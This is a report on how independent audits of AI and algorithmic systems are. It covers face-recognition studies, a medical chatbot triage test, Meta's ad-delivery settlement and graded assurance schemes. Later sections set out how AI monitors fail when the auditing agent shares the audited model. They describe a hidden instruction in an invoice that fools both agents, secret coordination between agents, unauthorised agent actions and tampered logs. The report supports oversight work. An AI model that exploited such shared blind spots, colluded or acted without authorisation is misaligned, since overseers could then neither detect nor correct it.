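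They found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86%. Casper and colleagues also found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some effect on government policy, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure may include problems that companies did address. A company might have fixed a flaw quietly, told only the evaluator, or announced a new safeguard without mentioning whose work had prompted it. Companies had less time to respond to the most recent findings, and they may have fixed some problems before the evaluator published anything. But even if companies had secretly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the other 77, or 43% of all 179, would still lack a proper response.

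The study shows that readers usually cannot find out whether an outside evaluation changed anything. It does not isolate the effect of medium independence, because the sample also included academic studies that developers had not agreed to. Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures, similar to those in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, for companies to respond to findings and for someone to verify the fixes. In OpenAI's case, that could mean inviting the reviewers back to test the repaired monitoring system.

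### Which claims an agreed audit can support

An audit by agreement is most useful for checking a specific claim a company has made about its own system. In late 2020, an employer could reasonably have relied on the Northeastern audit as evidence that pymetrics' standard process tested models against the four-fifths rule, because the auditors had read the code, tried to defeat it, and could have published a finding that it failed. The employer could not have relied on the audit for a model customised to its own needs or for a later version of the process.

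Adverse findings deserve more confidence, because the company has usually had a chance to correct the evaluator's mistakes. If a consultancy working for the vendor reports that the ranking software marks down applicants over 60, and the vendor has seen the draft and the data, employers have good reason to believe the finding. They have less reason to believe that the vendor has fixed the problem until the consultancy tests the software again.

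Medium independence provides much weaker evidence that a system is fair or safe overall. The vendor may have excluded some kinds of discrimination from the contract, or chosen a legal standard that misses the harm an applicant cares about. The consultancy can warn readers about these gaps, but its contract may not allow it to investigate them.

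## High independence: investigations the company does not control

Some investigators don't need the company's agreement. Journalists, academics and advocacy groups can test any product on public sale, and the company may learn of their work only when they publish. They choose their own questions but see very little of the system. Courts, regulators and the monitors they approve can make a company hand over information. A monitor can therefore see more of the system, but lawyers for both sides have often already agreed which question the monitor must answer.

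### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses whether a face in a photograph is male or female. The usual test sets contained few women and even fewer people with dark skin. For the Gender Shades study, they built their own test set from photographs of members of parliament, of whom about 45% were women and 46% had darker skin. They used the software as any developer building it into an app would.

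They sent their results to the companies in December 2017 with the names removed, then published them with the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version within 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii took about 190. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in this table is the difference, in percentage points, between the error rates for the groups with the most and fewest errors:

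| Company | Named in 2018? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

In 2018, all five products made the most errors on women with darker skin. The three named companies had improved a lot, while Amazon and Kairos had error rates roughly like those of the other three a year earlier. This fits the idea that public embarrassment made companies fix their products, but does not prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might have been improving too. Buolamwini was also measuring the effect of her own earlier audit, which accountants would call a self-review threat.

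The follow-up also showed that an error rate IBM had reported was misleading. IBM had reported 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. A customer who needed an answer for every photograph would have seen an error rate closer to 16.97%.

The improvement may not extend beyond this test. Gender Shades described its photographs in enough detail for a company to assemble a similar set and tune its software to that set. The study also covered only one task. In 2019, the US standards agency NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. It found false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

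### ChatGPT Health and the complaint about unrealistic tests

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes a more recent outside test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool. Researchers at the New York hospital group wrote 60 medical scenarios, ranging from minor complaints to emergencies, and three physicians decided how urgently each patient needed care. The researchers presented each scenario under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race, gender or lack of insurance, for a total of 960 interactions (TechBriefly's *ChatGPT Health fails to triage 52% of true emergencies* (2026)).

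The tool treated 52% of the emergencies as less serious than they were, according to Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). In one case it did not send a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to the emergency department. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said the tool recognised textbook emergencies but often misjudged how long a patient could safely wait in more complicated cases.

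The 960 interactions came from 60 scenarios with 16 versions each. Versions of the same scenario are not independent cases, so the sample is effectively smaller than 960. Only some of the scenarios were emergencies, and a few differently written cases could have moved the 52% figure considerably.

OpenAI objected that the study did not represent how people use ChatGPT Health. According to Digital Health Insights, the company intends the tool for conversations in which users add details in reply to follow-up questions, whereas the researchers relied on a single prompt. Companies often make this complaint about outside tests, and here it has some support. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) used 17 new scenarios to compare exam-style questions with messages written the way a patient might write them, and found that the format affected how often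 models appeared to fail. But it did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in its researchers' region, so it cannot show how much better that product would have done with a different format.

The complaint is a strong reason not to conclude from 60 invented scenarios that ChatGPT Health misjudges half of all real emergencies. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that the tool can miss an emergency described in a single message, as some users will surely describe theirs. OpenAI reported about 40 million daily users. If one in 10,000 of them were describing an emergency, that would be 4,000 people a day. Even if the failure rate in realistic conversations were 5% instead of 52%, the tool would still give about 200 of them dangerously relaxed advice.

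Longer conversations might not always help either. Digital Health Insights also reported that the tool tended to take symptoms less seriously when a friend or relative in the scenario played them down.

Only OpenAI has the conversations that would show how people really use the product, so when it calls the test unrealistic, it is asking readers to trust evidence they cannot see. The company has good reason not to publish people's medical questions, but it could run the same 60 scenarios as full conversations and release the results.

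### What outsiders miss

OpenAI also said that a separate, earlier study had used an older version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since corrected some of the problems (OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026)). Outside researchers will often hear this reply, because a company can change its product in a day while a journal may take months to publish a paper. They can answer it by rerunning their test, as Raji and Buolamwini did. But if a company updates its product without announcing it, researchers may not know a new test is needed.

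Outsiders also have trouble finding causes. IBM and Microsoft implied that more diverse training data had made their face software more accurate. Raji and Buolamwini could confirm the improvement, but they could not see the new data or find out what else the companies had changed.

A company's internal decisions are even harder to study from outside. The Mount Sinai test cannot show whether OpenAI's staff had noticed similar errors before launch, who saw the results, or why they thought the product was ready. A patient who received bad advice or a court might care about those facts. The test also came too late to affect the decision to launch.

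### The reviewer in the Meta settlement

Legal power can give an investigator access that outsiders lack. In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that the algorithms deciding which Facebook users saw housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled at once. It paid a $115,054 penalty, the legal maximum, and agreed to build a "variance reduction system" so that the people who saw each housing ad would more closely match the audience the advertiser had chosen.

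The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) with Meta provided for an independent reviewer to check the results every four months. Meta had 45 days to propose a reviewer with expertise in algorithmic fairness. The government could reject that choice and propose someone else, and if the two sides still disagreed, the court would choose. Neither side could nominate anyone it had already consulted on the case, and both had to disclose any other work the candidate had done for them in the previous five years. Meta paid the reviewer's fees.

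Meta had to give the reviewer the information "necessary to verify compliance". If Meta thought a request went too far, it had ten business days to resolve the dispute with the reviewer, then another twenty to resolve it with the government. After that, Meta and the government had to take it to the court. A consultancy working under an ordinary contract could only have complained or resigned. But Meta could mark information as confidential, and the reviewer could then share it only with the government.

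The parties also had to agree on what the reviewer would measure, and they chose the *variance* of each ad, which is roughly the share of its showings that would have to go to a different group to match the eligible audience. If women made up 50% of the eligible audience but only 40% of an ad's showings, the variance would be 10%. Meta had to keep a certain percentage of ads within a variance of 10%, and a lower percentage within 5%.

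Meta proposed the consultancy Guidehouse as reviewer, and the government agreed. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), its fifth report, covers May to August 2024. Meta met every target, including these for ads shown more than 1,000 times:

| Requirement | Target share of ads | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
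| Variance by estimated race of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's percentages matched Meta's exactly, but this provides limited assurance because Guidehouse calculated them from totals that Meta had supplied. The firm had no data on individual users for the period, so it created an artificial dataset to test how Meta sampled audiences and estimated users' race.

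Besides repeating Meta's arithmetic, Guidehouse found that some ads had unusually small samples or inconsistent counts, and recalculated the results as if all of those ads had failed. The largest change lowered one figure from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above its target of 80.1%. This is good evidence that the known flaws did not change the verdict, but it doesn't show that Meta's totals were correct.

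### What the reviewer's question left out

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined the same system without Meta's help. The researchers bought pairs of identical ads and labelled one of each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on. The ads were for hair products, golf, education, insurance and financial services, because Meta might have rejected a real housing ad without the label. The researchers ran 36 pairs, spent up to $20 on each ad, and aimed them at audiences drawn from North Carolina's voter records.

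Eighteen of the pairs, half the total, tested for differences by race. The variance exceeded 10% in all 18 without the system and was below 10% in all 18 with it. This result is partly circular because Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's baseline for the eligible audience, so they estimated it by averaging the results of the ads with the system on. Those ads were therefore likely to come out close to the estimated baseline.

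Their more important findings do not depend on that estimate. With the system on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per person reached. The hair-product ad, which Meta's algorithms would normally have shown mostly to Black women, ran in six of the pairs. In four of them, fewer people in both comparison groups saw it when the system was on, so Meta had made access more equal partly by reducing it for both groups.

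Guidehouse could have done its job perfectly and still missed this, because it received no information on costs and the settlement's targets counted showings rather than people. Imana and colleagues point out that an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as balanced between the sexes. The targets also gave small and large ads equal weight. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could have met the 81% target for race while leaving most showings uncorrected. Imana and colleagues show that the settlement allowed this, but they don't show that Meta did it.

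They also tested Meta's voluntary extension of the system to job and credit ads, which was outside Guidehouse's remit. Black users received 43–44% of the showings when the hair-product ad had a housing label, 55–60% when it had a job or credit label, and 60–65% when it had no label. This was a small experiment with a single ad, but it gives reason to doubt that the voluntary version works as well as the court-supervised one.

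The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* described Guidehouse's role as investigating and verifying whether the system met the agreed targets. A contributor to NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, argued that audits should stay close to yes-or-no questions if auditors can be liable for false assurance. Guidehouse's reports show both the advantage and the danger of that advice. Its finding that the system met the targets was clear and easy to enforce, but few people looking for a home would have thought to ask about those targets.

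### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a broader power over general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the information the Office has already requested is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel.

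The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can also demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. The evaluators would not need the developer's consent.

The Commission has been able to use its powers over these developers since 2 August 2026. It can also order them to reduce a risk, and can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over the most advanced AI.

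After four months, there is little or no record of how well Article 92 works. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over its AI tool Grok, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. But it did so under the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), so the case does not test Article 92.

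### Does legal power combine independence with access?

An investigator with legal power can, in principle, have an insider's access and an outsider's freedom. The Meta settlement achieved this only in part. The court could force Meta to answer requests from the reviewer, Guidehouse, and Meta could not simply dismiss Guidehouse if it disliked the findings. But Meta had proposed Guidehouse, paid it, and helped write the targets. Bogen notes that people tend to regard reviews like this as more independent. But by her own test of who controls the questions, Guidehouse's work seems closer to medium independence than to high.

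The need to reach a settlement explains much of this. If Meta and the government had failed to agree on targets by the end of 2022, the settlement would have lapsed and their legal dispute would have resumed. Both therefore had a reason to accept targets that were easy to measure and that Meta could meet. A regulator acting under Article 92 does not need to negotiate its questions, which is the best reason to expect more from it.

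A regulator still needs people who know what to ask for. Bogen warns that courts and government agencies may lack the expertise to interpret complicated statistical evidence. She describes a dispute between the lender Upstart and the monitor reviewing its lending for discrimination. They could not agree on how to determine whether a less discriminatory model would be equally accurate, because they disagreed about how to handle statistical uncertainty. A judge may be poorly placed to settle such a dispute, even with the power to order a company to hand over files.

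Outside experts hired by the Commission may still depend on the companies they examine. Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, and most of these rely on AI companies for fees or free use of their products. An expert who examines a developer for the Commission in March might need that developer's cooperation for other research in June. The Commission could reduce this dependence by paying for all the computing power and choosing experts who have no current work with the company.

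Politics can also weaken a legal power without anyone repealing it. The Justice Department decided whether to challenge Meta's reviewer, accept its targets or go back to court, so a government with other priorities could have let problems pass. The public would have had trouble noticing. The department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, although the settlement was due to run until June 2026. The department may just have stopped updating the page. In Europe, lawmakers have already postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and the officials who enforce the rest will face pressure from companies and from governments that want AI investment.

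### What a highly independent finding can support

An outsider can show convincingly that a product fails, because the vendor cannot choose the test or soften the report. If a university group sends the vendor's ranking software 1,000 pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's age, and the older applicant usually scores lower, an employer has good reason to stop using the software. Outsiders can also compare rival products, as Gender Shades did. Evaluators who depend on companies' goodwill may avoid such comparisons, and METR has acknowledged trying not to invite them between the four companies it studied.

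Outside investigators can still gain from a particular result. A journalist or academic who finds discrimination has a story or a paper, while one who finds nothing may not publish at all. Suppose ten groups separately test software that is fair, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. There is about a 40% chance that at least one will wrongly find discrimination, and that result may be the only one published. The best protection is for someone else to repeat the test. Imana and colleagues made this easier by publishing their data and using only tools available to any advertiser.

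If the university group finds no age gap, its finding deserves more trust than the same statement from the vendor, because the group had no reason to hide a bad result. But the group's test, like any black-box test, cannot show that the software is fair to every older applicant, that the next version will be fair, or that the vendor has no worse product in development.

An investigator with legal power could support some of these broader claims if that power covers internal records and unreleased versions and the investigator knows how to use it. The reader then has to check what the law or settlement required the investigator to examine. Guidehouse's reports are good evidence that Meta's own figures met the agreed targets, but someone else had to buy the ads to discover that fewer people were seeing them.

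## Turning independence into a stated level of assurance

A reader may have to study an audit's contract, its redactions and the settlement behind it to find out how much assurance the audit provides. Few employers or insurers will do that, so some researchers have proposed grading each audit. Safety engineers have graded their assessors' independence since at least 1998, but their standards set how independent an assessor must be before anyone relies on a dangerous machine. The AI schemes instead describe how far to trust an audit that has already taken place.

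### Independence grades in engineering

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as a controller that closes a valve before a tank overflows. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how much they must reduce a risk. The first edition, IEC (1998), already included tables that set the minimum independence of assessors using three grades: an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation. SIL 1 requires at least an independent person, and SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. For SIL 2 and SIL 3, the table reproduced in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* allows either of two neighbouring grades, depending on the circumstances.

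The grades are less strict than they sound. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) defines an independent person as someone separate from the activities and direct responsibilities of the stage under assessment, so an engineer from another project could qualify. Even an "independent organisation" can be part of the same company, according to IEC guidance reproduced by the automation company Omron, if it is skilled and its management and resources are separate from those of the developers. The inspection company Intertek (2026) offers to act as the independent organisation for outside clients at SIL 3 and above, presumably for a fee.

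An AI developer's internal auditors could reach the highest grade in IEC 61508, although Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit on its own too dependent to give outsiders credible assurance. The engineering rule is mainly meant to catch mistakes that a designer was too close to notice, and a colleague from another department can do that. An AI audit, however, often has to convince people who suspect the company of hiding something.

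The word "audit" can also mislead. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) explains that a functional safety *audit* checks whether staff follow suitable procedures, while a functional safety *assessment* judges whether the system is safe enough and recommends accepting or rejecting it. AI writers usually reserve "audit" for work more like the assessment, which is the more demanding of the two.

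Carmakers use a finer scale. ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, grades the independence of reviewers from I0 to I3:

| Grade | Who may carry out the review |
|---|---|
| I0 | The review is only recommended, but anyone who does it must not be the author of the work |
| I1 | The review is compulsory, and someone other than the author must do it |
| I2 | Someone outside the author's team, with a different direct superior |
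| I3 | Someone independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline* notes that the car industry's safety assessments require a higher grade of independence as the danger rises. A reviewer at I3 can still work for the same carmaker. Industries also differ on how closely independence should follow risk. IEC 61511, the version of IEC 61508 for chemical plants and refineries, is more relaxed and ignores the safety integrity level (SIL), according to the engineering company ABB, so a plant's owner has to decide early which standard to follow.

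All these scales measure one thing, the distance between the assessor and the people who did the work. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, divides independence into three parts. In the edition published by IEEE (2005), *technical* independence means that the checkers did not help develop the software and form their own understanding of the problem. *Managerial* independence means that they choose what to test and how, and can report without the developers' approval. *Financial* independence means that the developers do not control their budget. The standard then rates five common arrangements:

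| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical: a separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified: a separate team that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated: a separate organisation working beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal: the developer's own staff, preferably from outside the project | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
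| Embedded: the developer's own staff, working alongside the project | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The classical form is usually required where an error could cost lives, and the modified form suits the level below. NASA has applied a similar rule. Under the version of its policy described in *SWE-141*, a team funded and managed separately from the project had to check the software for human space flights and for projects costing more than $1 billion.

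People in AI call METR's staff at Anthropic "embedded", but they come closer to IEEE's integrated form because they belong to a separate organisation. IEEE rates technical independence as the weak point of that arrangement, because people who attend the same reviews can come to share assumptions.

Checkers and developers can also share assumptions through their tools. IEEE 1012 tells checkers to use their own test tools where they can, and to test any tool they share with the developers, because a fault in the tool could hide a fault in the software. This provision was minor when the shared tool was a compiler, but it matters much more when an auditor uses an AI model to examine the company that built it.

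### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, for audits of leading AI companies. Each level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, whether that conclusion is good or bad for the company:

| Level | Access | Reliance on company statements | Scope | Deception it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a system through an API, and a few internal documents, usually for some weeks | Heavy | One system | Hardly any, though it can reveal glaring gaps between policy and documents |
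| AAL-2, moderate | Some view of model internals, safety documents, incident records and interviews, for months | Moderate: conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | Favourable results picked from a larger set, but not sophisticated fraud or hidden systems |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, and continuous monitoring, for years | Low: auditors verify every material claim | Everything the company does | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
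| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice, continuously | Almost none | All systems, computing hardware and governance | Determined, well-funded deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

Suppose the audit concerns a chatbot's ability to help with cyberattacks. At AAL-1, the auditor might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the chatbot reliably helps with new kinds of attack. At AAL-2, the auditor could repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that staff followed the release rules for this chatbot. At AAL-3, the auditor could add that the company had not trained an undisclosed model above an agreed size. An AAL-4 auditor could say the same even if the company had tried very hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think governments might eventually need that level to verify an agreement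 between the United States and China.

When they published the scheme, they described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments were made soon, and they called both dates uncertain. METR's access at Anthropic since October resembles the access described in AAL-2, though access is only part of that level.

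They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every developer whose systems are no more than about a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The second group might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system less than three months behind the best at the time. Above AAL-2 the price rises steeply, to perhaps several million dollars a year. That may be hard to justify for a minor risk, but it is small compared with the harm a stolen or sabotaged model could do.

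Independence is only one factor in an audit's level. At AAL-1, auditors have to disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they also need cooling-off periods, published terms of engagement and income from a range of clients. At AAL-3, somebody other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. AAL-4 calls for several independently selected teams that share no dependencies. The rule on income would be difficult to apply in an industry with so few companies. Other professions often consider it a concern when one client supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees, but a firm that served only the six companies in the White House agreement, for equal fees, would get about 17% from each.

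A journalist who tests a public chatbot would not reach AAL-1, however independent they are, because that level requires access to several versions of the system and some non-public information. Testing by the developer's own engineers does not qualify for any level, because they are not third parties.

Some audits fall between levels. When METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system, they had access that suggests AAL-2, but the review lasted three weeks and covered a single subject, which suggests AAL-1. Either label alone would mislead some readers, so an auditor who states a level should also state the access, time and scope behind it.

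### Auditors that share the company's blind spots

AI agents now produce more records than people can read, so auditors use other agents to read them, as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in did. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that an auditor can then be independent in the ordinary sense and still fail where the company fails. They first published their scheme in September 2026. It grades an audit from 0 to 3 on three axes and takes the lowest grade as the result:

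| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Which AI components auditor and auditee share | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own operators, or the system itself | Same model, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | Anyone, including the AI system under audit |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different version of the model, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The company or its AI provider, but not the AI system |
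| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | A different model family, supplier and tools; at most a shared cloud service | Nobody after the moment of recording, without leaving traces |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and simple checks that anyone can repeat | Nobody, unless they broke the secure hardware |

Ghanem and Al-Bander call the components on the second axis the *substrate*. If a company will not disclose which ones it uses, the audit can score at most 1 on that axis.

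In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that different people had written separately from one specification, and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Sharing an AI model probably makes joint failures even more likely. If a malicious instruction hidden in an invoice deceives the company's agent, it may well deceive an auditing agent built on the same model.

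The effect depends on how strongly the two parties' mistakes go together. Let pA be the probability that the company's system misses a fault, pB the probability that the auditor misses it, and ρ (rho) the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated mistakes to 1 for identical ones. The probability that both miss the fault is:

P(both miss) = pA pB + ρ √(pA(1 − pA) pB(1 − pB))

The first term is what chance alone would produce. The second adds the faults that both miss because they tend to be wrong about the same things. If each party misses 10% of faults, the first term is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 and the square root is 0.09, so the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ. Dividing by the company's 10% miss rate gives the share of its misses that get past the auditor as well:

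| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Share of the company's misses that the auditor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.44 | 5.0% | 50% |
| 0.89 | 9.0% | 10% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

On its own, the auditor catches 90% of all faults in every row, so a test of its general ability would not reveal the difference.

The figure of 0.44 is derived from a study of AI models used as judges. Nine models from seven families made such similar mistakes that together they were equivalent to only about two independent judges. For n judges with correlation ρ, the effective number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), and setting this to 2 for nine judges gives ρ = 0.44. At that correlation, even 100 judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent ones. So an auditor who has several AI models confirm a finding may gain much less assurance than the same number of independent judges would provide, even when the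 models come from different companies.

Ghanem and Al-Bander compare this with the range in IEC 61508, where only about 0.5% to 5% of failures in diverse electronic equipment are expected to have a common cause. In their model, the judges' correlation implies a share of 46%. But the judges were scoring text, not auditing a company, and Ghanem and Al-Bander did not re-examine how the study reached its figure. Even the row for ρ = 0 is an ideal, since two reviewers who share nothing can both fail on the same hard case.

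Ghanem and Al-Bander's best-known figure comes from an invented example in which an AI agent matches a company's invoices to its orders. The company's internal auditors check it with a second agent from the same model family, using logs that the company's AI provider keeps. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of the first agent's misses have a cause that also affects the second, which gives a correlation of about 0.89. The second agent then catches 9.9% of what the first missed. They also assume that the internal team reports 60% of what its agent catches, so the audit would report 5.9% of the missed faults (9.9% × 0.6), or about 59 in every 1,000.

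Ghanem and Al-Bander chose both of these inputs, which nobody has measured. When they varied the shared causes between 80% and 95% and the reporting rate between 40% and 80%, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The figure leaves out anything the human auditors would find in their own tests, so it is not an estimate of how well internal audit works. The model also has no penalty for false alarms, so an auditor that flagged every invoice would get a perfect catch rate.

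The general point holds despite these criticisms, because it depends only on the formula and the fairly safe assumption that copies of a model make similar mistakes. It also suggests a cheap remedy, which is to have a person repeat the most important checks or a short conventional program compare each invoice with its order. Neither shares an AI component with the company, and such checks can earn a 3 on the scheme's second axis. The program checks only what its author thought of, though, so it would replace the AI auditor for some faults but not others.

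### Evidence that someone could have altered

The 5.9% applies to only two of the four kinds of fault in the example: a hidden instruction that stops the agent from raising an alarm, and a duplicate invoice with changed payment details. The audit finds no cases of the other two, which are an employee rewriting the log afterwards and secret coordination between the two agents. In the model, auditors can detect these only with records that show tampering, and ordinary provider logs don't show it.

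A company can make its records tamper-evident by computing a short digital fingerprint of each entry and regularly depositing a combined fingerprint with an outside witness. If anyone later edits an entry, the fingerprints will no longer match. This earns grade 2, though the company could still have written a false entry in the first place. For grade 3, the record has to come from a secure enclave, which proves which program produced the record but not that the program is a good one.

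This axis is separate from access. An auditor who receives a developer's weights, code and every log has excellent access, but still scores only 1 on this axis if the developer could have edited the logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander conclude that even white-box access is insufficient when nobody can vouch for the files.

Authentic records can also be incomplete. A company that runs verification services observed 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, its software had stopped exactly at its size limit. The fingerprint of half a page is genuine, but a reader could mistake it for the fingerprint of the whole page. Likewise, the hiring vendor could have earned a 3 for evidence despite loading only the scored applications into a secure enclave.

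Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from and what was left out. They report this beside the grades instead of including it in them, so a reader who looks only at the final grade will miss unfinished observations and omissions.

### Is an audit only as good as its lowest grade?

Suppose a regulator appoints an auditor, who examines a company's agent using the company's own model and relies on the agent's own account of its actions. The grades for the appointment, the model and the evidence are 3, 0 and 0, respectively. Averaging them would give the audit a 1, but the weakest-link rule gives it a 0. The argument for this rule is that a company seeking an undeserved favourable report needs to defeat only one safeguard. A captured auditor will sign a favourable report whatever the evidence shows, an auditor with the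 company's blind spots will miss what the company missed, and falsified evidence can mislead an honest expert.

Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the lowest-grade rule against their own model. For all 64 combinations of grades, they calculated the audit's chance of catching and reporting the kind of fault it handles worst, then compared it with each scoring rule on a common scale. Averaging the grades overstated the audit's value in 92% of combinations, taking the lowest grade in 27%, and multiplying the grades in 16%. But multiplying understated it in 34%, compared with 23% for the lowest grade. These results are good evidence against averaging but, as Ghanem and Al-Bander accept, only weak evidence for the lowest grade in particular. They keep the rule partly because it is easy to read and shows which axis needs work.

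More basically, a 2 on one axis may not be equivalent to a 2 on another. Suppose someone split the second-lowest grade for control in two, to distinguish internal teams that report to a manager from those that report to the board. An outside firm hired by the company would move from 2 to 3. If its audit already had a 3 on the other two axes, its overall grade would also rise from 2 to 3, even though the audit hadn't changed.

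The model itself suggests that strength on one axis can partly offset weakness on another. Compare an outside firm that scores 2 on every axis with an internal team that scores 1 for control and 3 for the other two. These are the model's figures for faults such as the hidden instruction:

| | Outside firm (2, 2, 2) | Internal team (1, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Catches what the company missed | 50.9% | 85.9% |
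| Reports what it catches | 90% | 60% |
| Catches and reports | 45.8% | 51.6% |
| Overall grade | 2 | 1 |

The internal team has the lower grade but discloses more faults, because its better tools more than make up for its reluctance to report what it finds. This ranking depends on the assumed numbers. The outside firm would disclose more if the internal team reported less than about 53% of what it caught, or if the internal team's tools were no better than the firm's at catching this kind of fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat the second case as a serious possibility.

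But only control and shared components can offset each other, because the model multiplies a catch rate by a reporting rate. High grades on those two axes can't make up for a low grade on evidence. If an employee has rewritten the log and left no trace, a more independent auditor with better tools still has nothing to find. In the example, an auditor graded 3 on control, 3 on shared components and 1 on evidence catches 86% or more of the first two kinds of fault and none of the other two.

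The weakest-link rule is therefore most convincing when evidence is the weak point and the company might be dishonest. If the company is honest, logs it could have altered are still accurate, and a useful audit may get a low grade for its evidence. The overall grade is also coarse. In the model, audits with a grade of 1 catch anywhere from nothing, in the worst case, to 51.6%. Publishing all three grades takes no extra work and lets readers apply the rule only where it makes sense.

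Readers should also ask who assigned the grades. The company that observed the web addresses gave itself a 2 for control and a 2 for evidence, and acknowledged that a self-awarded grade is a claim without independent control. Ghanem and Al-Bander advise readers to remember that people who propose audit frameworks may have an interest in the market for audits.

### One audit under three schemes

In a hypothetical audit, a leading developer hires an outside firm to find out whether its internal AI agents have taken unauthorised actions. The firm works for four months with partial access to the models' internals. It reads unredacted safety documents, interviews staff in several departments and confirms that the models it tests are the ones in use. The developer pays a fixed fee. The firm chooses its own tests and can publish any finding after removing security details.

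The two million agent logs are far too many for the firm's staff to read, so the firm reads them with an AI agent. The agent uses the developer's newest model and tools and runs on the developer's servers. The developer's engineers could edit the logs without leaving a trace.

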